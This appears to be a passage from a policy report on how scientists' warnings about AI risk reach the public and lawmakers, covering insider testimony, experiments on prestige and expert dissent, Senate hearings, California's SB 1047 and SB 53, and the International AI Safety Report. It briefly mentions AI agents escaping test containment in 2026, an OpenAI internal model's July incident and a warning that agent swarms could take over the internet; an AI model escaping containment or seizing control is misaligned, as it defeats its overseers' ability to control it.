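In his letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and those who had "trained on my work". He discussed Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. He granted that staff have far more information than the public but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

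Bengio's advice conflicts with what he had said a month earlier. If company scientists notice risks months before everyone else, the public needs some of them to stay and speak. If every worried researcher at Anthropic followed Coxon, their warnings would be well informed for perhaps six months, and after that only less worried people would see the new models. Bengio could answer that staff who stay rarely change anything, and that LawZero, his non-profit, needs them more. He may be right, but he is also recruiting them, and their departure would leave outside scientists like him with less information.

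Miles Brundage has been trying to give outsiders access that does not depend on working for an AI company. He advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI and left in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for such AI. He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence. OpenAI offered to support his work with funding, API credits and early access to models, and he recognised that accepting could compromise that independence or appear to.

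In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier companies. He is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposed giving auditors access to companies' internal records. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself, so it would not earn fees from the companies, but it would gain influence if governments made audits compulsory. If his plan works, an auditor could have knowledge as recent as an employee's without holding shares or fearing dismissal. Brundage could not offer such recent knowledge himself, because his inside knowledge was more than a year old when he launched AVERI.

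Current employees can speak publicly too. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 of them (more than 1,300, according to Nolan) signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The signatories had current knowledge, and there were too many of them to dismiss as a few disgruntled people. But a letter that so many employees and some of their bosses are all willing to sign is unlikely to accuse a particular company of wrongdoing.

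Coxon, who left Anthropic, and Hubinger, who still works there, agree that AI could kill everyone and that the company has not solved the problem. But Hubinger says that Anthropic is "trying its best", while Coxon says that it is not acting responsibly. Hubinger has worked there much longer than Coxon did and may know better. Still, a salary is more likely to influence an employee's judgement of their employer than the rest of their testimony, so an official should check that judgement against the company's records before relying on it.

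## Experiments on how audiences respond to prestige and expert disagreement

Most people who hear a warning from Hinton or Coxon will react to who is speaking and whether another expert disagrees, and few will check the warning against a company's records. Researchers have measured both reactions in experiments, though mostly on subjects other than AI. A famous name can change even specialists' judgements a great deal, and a visible dispute can make experts look more divided than they are. Telling people that experts agree does much less to change which policies they support.

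### A Nobel laureate's name on a paper

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how much an author's name affects expert reviewers. Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, two economists at Chapman University, had written a finance paper together. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, showing them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up its authors.

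The fairest comparison covers the 313 reviewers who agreed to take part before they saw any name:

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (laureate) | 22.6% | 58.8% |

All the reviewers read the same paper, so the difference of 43 percentage points between the first and last rejection rates comes from the author's name. Smith's name lowered the rejection rate more than Inoua's name raised it.

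Reviewers who saw Smith's name were more likely to say that the data supported the conclusions. They had the whole text and the training to judge it, so they had less reason to rely on his name than people who can't follow a paper. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone spreads to things the judge has not assessed separately. Reviewers had little reason to flatter Smith, because he would not learn who they were.

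The experiment used one paper in one field, and it can't show whether the paper deserved rejection. Smith was also writing about his own subject, so we don't know whether his name would have helped as much on a paper about virology. Less personal kinds of prestige seem to matter less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and found only weak evidence that the standing of an author's country or university affected the ratings (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 2021). An ordinary professor at a famous university may therefore get little of the benefit that Hinton gets from his Nobel Prize.

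These results make one of Goldman's tests, agreement from other experts, less reliable. If specialists praise Hinton's argument, some of the praise may be due to his reputation. An official could reduce this problem by sending written testimony to specialists without saying who wrote it, although Hinton's and LeCun's views are so well known that many would guess.

### A few dissenters

For *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Aklin and Urpelainen gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Hearing of even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. They infer that the public assumes scientists largely agree unless told otherwise,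 and that a stronger consensus will not raise support until the sceptics are almost silent.

If people react the same way to AI, LeCun can weaken support for regulation just by disagreeing visibly with Hinton, even if he doesn't win the argument. Campaigners would also gain little by recruiting more scientists who agree with Hinton, as long as a few well-known ones disagree.

### Showing both sides along with the numbers

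False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when expert opinion or evidence is not evenly split. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether also reporting the actual split is enough to remedy this.

He first showed participants how many critics had given a film good, mixed and bad reviews, and asked them to estimate its overall score. Some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. In three studies with about 800 people in total, those who read the excerpts were worse at telling films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect sizes, measured as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (Cohen's d), were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The effect was largest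 when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it.

Koehler then used real opinions from a panel of leading economists. On one question, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars, and 2% disagreed. They split 38% to 36% on whether raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw the percentages for one question, and some also read one comment from each side. The experimenter told those who read comments how he had chosen them.

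The comments made economists seem less united on the questions where they nearly all agreed. They also made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement on those questions to guide government policy. The effects were modest, accounting for roughly 2% to 3% of the variation in answers. The comments had little effect on the questions that divided economists.

The numbers alone did not correct the impression the two comments gave, but they may still help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement about the scientific consensus reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change. A journalist who reports how experts are split will probably mislead readers less than one who doesn't, though some readers will still remember two experts arguing.

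Koehler also found that participants were more willing to use expert opinion to guide policy when the first comment they read came from an economist who agreed with the statement (an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale) than when the dissenter's comment came first (2.87). The order didn't affect how united the economists seemed, so we shouldn't conclude much about whether a Senate committee should call Hinton or LeCun first.

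### Telling people that experts agree

Climate campaigners have long used the opposite approach, telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tried this message on volunteers recruited mainly through social media. Of the 10,527 participants, about 3,500 saw the standard message and about 3,500 saw an unrelated one. Beforehand, participants thought on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed.

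The last column below converts each effect into the percentage of the comparison group that an average person who saw the message would outscore, assuming answers follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would give 50%.

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
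| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People learned from the message what scientists think, but it barely changed their own views, and its effect on support for public action was too small to distinguish from zero. The data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on that support as if it had a small positive effect, which is weak evidence for no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, also found that climate messages did not change support for public action.

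The message did not backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. They corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the truth. But in an experiment with 1,329 Americans, *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* found that politicising the science undermined the effect of a consensus statement on nearly all partisans.

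Some researchers believe that learning about the consensus is a "gateway" that changes people's beliefs first and their policy views later. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* disputes a well-known study behind this theory. It argues that the supposed effects on wider beliefs were correlations unrelated to whether participants had seen the message. The 27-country experiment did not test the whole sequence, so a slow or indirect effect remains possible, but reading one message once is not enough to change policy views.

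The findings from the experiments on dissent and those on consensus can both be true. Hearing that scientists disagree may give people a reason to put off a costly policy, but people who hear that scientists agree still have to judge whether the policy is worth the cost.

### Who delivers a warning about AI

Few experiments attribute the same AI warning to an academic, a company executive and a former employee. The closest evidence comes from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, in which Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a favourable or unfavourable text about AI's effect on the environment, from a scientist or a news outlet, and compared them with people who saw no text. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100.

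| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Responses depended heavily on what the text said and hardly at all on who said it. The messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one of the many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators that use AI, and one such result among so many could easily be chance. The unfavourable texts also raised support for regulating AI companies, by about 5 points on a 200-point scale.

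This doesn't show that the public would treat Hinton and a journalist alike. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. The scientist was not a famous laureate, and claims about electricity use are much easier to believe than claims about extinction. *Data for* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more relevant design, in which 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. It does not include results.

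People do say they trust academics. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, but AI researchers at universities were among the sources others trusted. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and people who say they trust professors may not change their minds when one speaks.

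In focus groups in summer 2026, liberals found AI company leaders' warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. In August, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of, and the case for worrying about catastrophe became much more persuasive.

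The comparison is only weak evidence, because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random and changed other parts of the script between rounds. It was also looking for a message that would win support for AI safety rules. But the result makes sense, because a listener who suspects Altman of hype has less reason to doubt a break-in that Hugging Face itself reported. If the result holds up, outside scientists may persuade people more by explaining a documented incident than by giving their own estimate of the risk.

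Participants in the July groups also supported six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So Hinton may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win their support for the rules he wants. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that prominent people's warnings have made the public more interested in regulating AI. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* makes the same case, based on a test of messages on 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest.

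### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured an audience's opinions before and after a live argument about AI catastrophe. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. The paper reports results for the 89 people, out of about 180 in the room, whose before and after answers Kestin and Soares could match.

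The audience estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The abstract instead reports the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. That change looks larger because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only in large jumps.

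Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two people in the last row changed their minds. The pattern in the other rows is stronger, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several new arguments might decide they had known less than they thought, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

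There was no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room full of worried people. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey. Soares helped write up the results of his own talk, although he and Kestin discuss most of these limitations.

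We can learn little from the event about how prestige or expert disagreement affects audiences. Nobody heard the same talk from a less well-known speaker, and Kestin raised the objections as a moderator, not as an expert who believed them. A better test would randomly assign people to watch Hinton alone, LeCun alone, or both. Until somebody does this, claims about the effect of their public dispute are mostly guesswork. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that disagreement among experts such as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun contributes to the public's conflicted view of AI. That is plausible, but the surveys cited for it show that the public is conflicted without identifying the cause.

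### From the public to legislators

None of these experiments used legislators. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found a mixture of optimism and pessimism that varied widely depending on how AI was used. As a survey, it doesn't show how officials respond to a laureate or to disagreement among experts.

Results from the public may not apply to legislators. Koehler's participants earned 25 cents for a few minutes' work and could not question the economists. A senator can question Hinton, ask staff to check his answers and call another witness the following week, which should reduce the influence of a single quotation. Legislators also face pressures that survey participants don't, including party leaders, lobbyists and the cost of whatever they vote for. If a message can't change what people say on a questionnaire, where they face none of these pressures,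 it probably won't change a vote by itself.

However, prestige could matter more in politics than in a survey, because senators can quote experts to justify positions they already hold. One who wants to regulate AI can quote a Nobel laureate, and one who doesn't can quote LeCun. Experience may not protect officials from the halo effect either, since the finance reviewers showed it despite knowing far more about their subject than most senators know about neural networks.

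### Why climate is an imperfect comparison

Between 97% and 99.9% of peer-reviewed climate papers agree that human activity is changing the climate, according to figures in the 27-country study. A television debate between one climate scientist and one sceptic therefore misrepresents the field. Experts agree far less about AI catastrophe. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey were divided even over whether the risk was as high as 5%, so a journalist who shows that experts disagree about this is reporting accurately.

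A consensus message about AI would also be hard to write because AI researchers are estimating the probability of something that may never happen, whereas climate scientists agree about something that is already happening. Using the same survey, a campaigner could truthfully say that most researchers see at least a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, and an opponent that most put it below one in ten. Either figure could also be challenged with the mean answer to the survey's extinction question, which Kestin and Soares give as 16.2%, more than three times the median. The 27-country study suggests that even 88% agreement, the share of leading climate scientists who call climate change a crisis, may be too low to persuade people.

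Showing only Hinton and LeCun can still mislead, because both hold more extreme views than most of their colleagues. Viewers may conclude that researchers are either terrified or unconcerned, when many think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth preventing. The pairing can also create false balance on narrower questions. Most researchers in Field's survey thought their technical colleagues should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a debate that suggested an even split on that question would misrepresent the field. Koehler's results suggest that audiences are most likely to be misled on questions like this, where experts mostly agree. A committee that has invited both men could add a witness whose estimate is close to the median, and ask all three the same precisely worded questions.

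## How scientists' disagreement figured in policy decisions

Officials who get conflicting advice from eminent scientists can put off a decision, follow the expert they already agree with, or ask a group of specialists to weigh the evidence. Officials have done all three in AI policy since 2023. The records rarely show why they chose one course over another. A legislature that does nothing, for example, may be waiting for the scientists to agree, or it may have other reasons and find their disagreement convenient.

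| Effect | What it looks like | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | No decision, or a later one | Officials who say they need better evidence, and who act once they have it |
| Choosing the congenial expert | An official quotes one side | Signs that the official held the view before hearing the expert |
| Setting up a body to weigh the evidence | A panel or working group | Members from both sides, and laws that follow the panel's findings |

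### Two Senate hearings in 2023

Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law on 25 July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. LeCun, then at Meta, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. The other witnesses that day were Benjamin Jensen, who studies military strategy, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's AI industry.

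The official records list only one senator, Jon Ossoff of Georgia, as present at both hearings (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024; Senate Intelligence Committee, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Nobody at the second hearing mentioned the first, so the Senate heard both sides without having them respond to each other.

| Question | Bengio and Russell in July | LeCun in September |
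|---|---|---|
| When might machines match human intelligence? | Bengio: within a few years or decades | Perhaps in a decade or two |
| Who should have the trained models? | Bengio: companies should stop releasing the large ones | Everyone should have the basic ones, because openness makes them safer |
| What should governments do? | Create an agency, license developers, and take dangerous systems off the market | Agree on common standards, but not regulate open models "out of existence" |

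The two forecasts in the first row overlap, which is surprising. LeCun added that his number might be wrong, and Bengio told the senators that research was impossible to predict. In 2023 they disagreed much more about whether companies should give away powerful models than about when human-level AI might arrive. Meta, LeCun's employer, had released Llama 2 a week before Bengio testified, so LeCun was also defending the company's business.

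### What the senators drew from each

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, and the scientists who testified seem to have agreed on the central recommendation before they met. Blumenthal said in his opening statement that he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency. He had read the witnesses' written testimony by then, but he also said licences and outside testing already had support from both parties after earlier hearings. Russell then said he supported several ideas the committee had discussed, including licensing and a national agency.

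Blumenthal did not accept everything the scientists wanted. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter that March asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

Senator Blumenthal made the testimony sound more certain than it was. He told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio replied that it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei had forecast two to three years, but for AI that could help many more people carry out biological attacks.

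Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee that, by his calculations, the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely to appear. The transcript contains no calculation, and no senator asked for one, though they should have. It would have been hard to produce, because it requires estimates of how likely a rogue AI is without regulation and how well companies would obey the rules.

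The clearest sign that testimony influenced Blumenthal is his response to Russell's proposal for AI recalls. Russell proposed that regulators force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists to build biological weapons. The company could sell the system again only after showing that it would not break the rules again. Russell thought this would give companies a strong reason to understand their own systems. Blumenthal later returned to the idea. As a state attorney general, he had seen consumers ignore product recalls, and he thought recalls for AI would need strong enforcement. Because he was adapting Russell's proposal, this is better evidence of influence than his agreement on an agency he already wanted.

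Blumenthal also read out a story from Russell's written testimony about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal took it as a lesson about underestimating human ingenuity, but it is equally a reason to be careful about trusting famous scientists, including Bengio. Nobody at the hearing gave an example of an eminent scientist who had predicted a breakthrough that never came.

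At the July Senate hearing, Bengio argued that academic researchers are a good "yardstick" because many have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations, though he admitted they are not perfect. Russell said he had negotiated for three years to get data from a large social media platform, but the company withdrew at the end. An official at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told him he was about the tenth person with the same story.

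Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, told LeCun that talk of "democratizing access" to AI reminded him of social media companies in the late 1990s, which had promised to work out the safeguards later. LeCun replied that AI would become basic infrastructure, like the internet, and that open software had become dominant there because it was safer and easier to adapt. Ding agreed about basic infrastructure but was less convinced that openness was the best way to reduce the harms of specific powerful models.

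Warner later asked whether the public should trust companies alone to test their models. LeCun said this was why regulations existed for finished products, such as driver-assistance systems. Warner still thought LeCun was mostly leaving the decision to companies. The other two witnesses wanted more outside scrutiny than LeCun did. Jensen suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration. Ding cited a proposal to let outside researchers study copies of a model saved during training. Apollo Research later needed this kind of access for its experiment on OpenAI's o3.

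Some senators at the September hearing were closer to LeCun's position, but they gave their own reasons. John Cornyn asked why Congress should regulate AI when the government already regulated the industries that used it. Marco Rubio, who had arrived after the witnesses' statements, worried that limits would put the United States at a disadvantage in a war. Ossoff thought the discussion focused too much on risk. Nothing in the Senate Intelligence Committee transcript suggests that LeCun had persuaded any of them.

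When Ron Wyden asked who would be responsible if AI led the government to spy on an American illegally, LeCun said the question was far outside his expertise. He also declined to judge the European Union's AI law in detail. But when senators asked about legislation, he offered to put them in touch with the right people, in one case Meta's own staff. Unlike a company's scientist, an academic who doesn't know the answer has no lobbyists to pass the question to, which leaves a gap in the evidence.

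### Why Congress did not act

On 8 September 2023, eleven days before LeCun testified, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on his subcommittee, published a framework for an AI law. It included licensing requirements and an independent oversight body, much as Bengio and Russell had recommended. Congress did not enact it. Three years later, Bengio was still asking governments at the Security Council to require licences.

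The hearings suggest that Congress's inaction on AI had causes other than the scientists' disagreement, because senators described similar inaction on technology laws that no dispute among Turing Award winners had held up. Hawley complained in July that the Senate talked a lot about large technology companies and never passed anything important. Warner said in September that Congress had "done nothing" about social media, even though companies had said they were willing to accept rules.

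Angus King gave another reason at the end of the September hearing. He asked the witnesses to draw up a list of four problems that Congress should address, because senators could not begin to write a law until they knew what it was meant to solve. He suggested watermarks, lost jobs and copyright. His difficulty was that AI raised too many problems at once, which would have been true even if LeCun and Bengio had agreed about everything.

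### California's SB 1047

California came much closer to acting when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

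Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, supported the bill in a letter that August. They called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and stressed that it required no licence or government permission to train or release a model and let companies assess their own risks. A year earlier Bengio had told the Senate that licences were urgent, so he was now defending a much weaker law than he wanted.

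Three equally well-known scientists opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the deep-learning boom, argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She thought this would discourage companies from releasing open models, which universities depend on. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, said that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. He compared this to regulating a blender but not the electric motor inside it. LeCun called the fear of extinction behind the bill an illusion.

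Li's concern about universities was reasonable, since most academic safety research uses open models or paid access to closed ones. Part of her argument was that a duty to shut models down would deter developers from releasing them, but the final bill applied that duty only to models a company directly controlled. Her objection about liability was stronger, because a developer could not be sure how a court would treat harm from a model somebody else had altered.

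The opponents also had more obvious commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill. Li had recently co-founded World Labs, and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, was campaigning against the bill. Ng ran a fund that started AI companies. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but an official weighing testimony should have known about them.

The debate over the bill is the clearest case in the record of politicians choosing experts who agreed with them. Wiener publicised the support of Hinton and Bengio, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, cited Li when she came out against the bill. This does not show that the scientists changed either politician's mind. Wiener had introduced the bill months before the letter, and Pelosi represented San Francisco, where many AI companies are based.

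### What the governor's veto message says

Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he names no scientist from either side. Some of his reasons resemble theirs:

| Newsom's position | Who had argued something similar |
|---|---|
| Small, specialised models may prove as dangerous as the expensive ones in the bill | Neither group made this its main argument |
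| The bill ignores whether people use a model for risky purposes or with sensitive data | Ng, most directly |
| Rules need to rest on evidence about how AI is developing | Both sides could agree |
| California cannot wait for a major catastrophe before it acts | Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig |

The first reason, that small models may be equally dangerous, is an odd one for a veto because the obvious remedy is to regulate them too, which would have alarmed Li and LeCun even more. Newsom says that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That is possible, but a state can regulate the largest models without claiming that smaller ones are safe.

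His second reason, which is close to Ng's view, has merit. A hospital might use a cheap model to make decisions about patients while a company uses an expensive one to edit emails, and the bill would have covered only the company's model. The bill's supporters could answer that it was meant to prevent catastrophes and that other laws could deal with hospitals.

The demand for evidence was the main justification for delay. Newsom wanted a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Companies hold much of the best evidence for this, because they know what their unreleased models can do and how quickly those models are improving. SB 1047 would have required them to document some of it. Without a disclosure requirement, a governor may wait a long time for that evidence.

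In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, so it doesn't show that he simply took LeCun's side. It also doesn't show how much the scientists mattered compared with the industry. In its third paragraph, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, which was one of Li's main concerns. He left that concern out of the message, so the message is an incomplete guide to his reasons.

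### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help develop a new approach. She led a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. None of the three had signed the scientists' letter supporting SB 1047. Li was one of the bill's best-known opponents, so she was an odd choice to lead the group if Newsom wanted it to be neutral.

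The group's final report, published in June 2025, was more favorable to regulation than the bill's supporters might have feared. It warned that powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm without proper safeguards. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to assess models, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that incident reports be collected.

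The report also addressed the problem with Newsom's demand for evidence. Li and her colleagues argued that good evidence includes modelling, simulations and lessons from history, as well as harm that has already happened. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode, for example, to know that it would do great damage. They discussed tobacco and oil companies, whose private research had shown dangers long before the public learned of them. Their argument is close to Bengio's case for acting before the evidence is complete, although Li, who led the report, had opposed the bill he supported.

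Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto:

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required, with copies to the attorney general | Large developers must publish them |
| Outside audits | Compulsory every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
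| Legal action | Possible over harm or an imminent threat | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |

The dates help show which parts of SB 53 came from the working group. An early version of the bill already protected whistleblowers in early 2025, so that part cannot have come from the June report. Wiener added the main disclosure rules in July, a few weeks after the report recommended disclosure, and the governor's office said the law built on the report. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that scientists' advice changed a law, because the timing, the content and the officials' own explanation are all consistent with that influence.

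Even this law did not require the outside assessment of models that the group had favoured. Companies that wanted to avoid audits, shutdown duties and liability for harm got most of what they wanted from the veto. Scientists on both sides could claim partial success, but it is hard to say how much their arguments shaped the compromise and how much it reflected what Newsom was willing to sign.

SB 53 also leaves academics with limited information. Companies report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised summaries. Academics can learn from these that something went wrong at an AI company, but they probably can't work out why.

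### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have tried a similar approach internationally. After a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, they asked Bengio to chair a scientific review of advanced AI and its risks. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition, and around 30 countries nominated people to an advisory panel.

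The design of Bengio's report makes it harder to use the report to argue for his own well-known views. It summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, and the first full edition had advisers with very different opinions, including Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about catastrophic AI. LeCun had cited Narayanan's work on misinformation to the Intelligence Committee in 2023.

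Where the experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion. On loss of control, the 2025 edition explained that some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Including the middle position avoids the false balance of a debate between two extremes. But the report does not state how many experts hold each view or which of them have the better arguments, so ministers can find support in it either for doing nothing or for licensing AI.

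The International AI Safety Report calls the official's problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. The dilemma is worse when companies hold the evidence. The 2026 edition acknowledges that developers have reasons to keep important information private, and that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. It treats the missing information as a gap in the science.

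Admitting the gap is honest but does not fill it. The authors can study published papers, the safety documents that companies choose to release, and the findings of evaluators with some access, but they cannot require a company to hand over its logs. When they wrote in February 2026 that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, they could not have predicted what OpenAI's most capable internal model would do that July.

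The field was also moving too fast for a yearly report, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. A panel can help officials who want to know what scientists think, but governments can ignore its report. *Time* reported that the United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

### At the Security Council

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in late September 2026 with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. In his October letter to company researchers, Bengio describes the meeting as the council's first on a danger that no single country had built or could contain. He says all three called for a slowdown.

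It is doubtful that a university scientist changed the companies' position, because Amodei had already called for a slowdown about two weeks earlier, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Veiga reports that Amodei had also warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That warning was more specific than most of what Bengio has said about timing, and it came from someone with access to unreleased models.

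The companies may even have made Bengio more persuasive, because a diplomat who doubted that a professor could know what was happening inside OpenAI could hear much the same warning from its chief executive. The Senate had similarly heard from both a company executive and academics in July 2023, when Amodei testified beside Bengio and Russell.

Bengio himself doubted that the speeches would lead to enough action, and he did not expect sufficient regulation in time even though the companies were asking for it. He accused their leaders of acting as if they had no choice. He recalled that in 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

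The comparison is more discouraging than Bengio makes it sound. Baruch's plan grew out of a report written largely by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The danger he described was already clear, because atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. His standing and inside knowledge still did not get the United States and the Soviet Union to trust each other. If governments reject Bengio's advice on AI, his lack of access to frontier models may not be the reason.

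### The October letter

On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked in a letter for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that they wanted companies to tell this body about every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports to become public eventually. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the group drafted it after talking to people in AI and computer security.

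Outside scientists are well placed to make this request, because they can call for an independent review of OpenAI's logs without having seen the logs themselves. Public reports would also give them better evidence for their next warning. The request avoids most of the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, because LeCun, who blames the 2026 incidents on leaky sandboxes, has as much reason to want better sandboxes as someone who fears the agents inside them.

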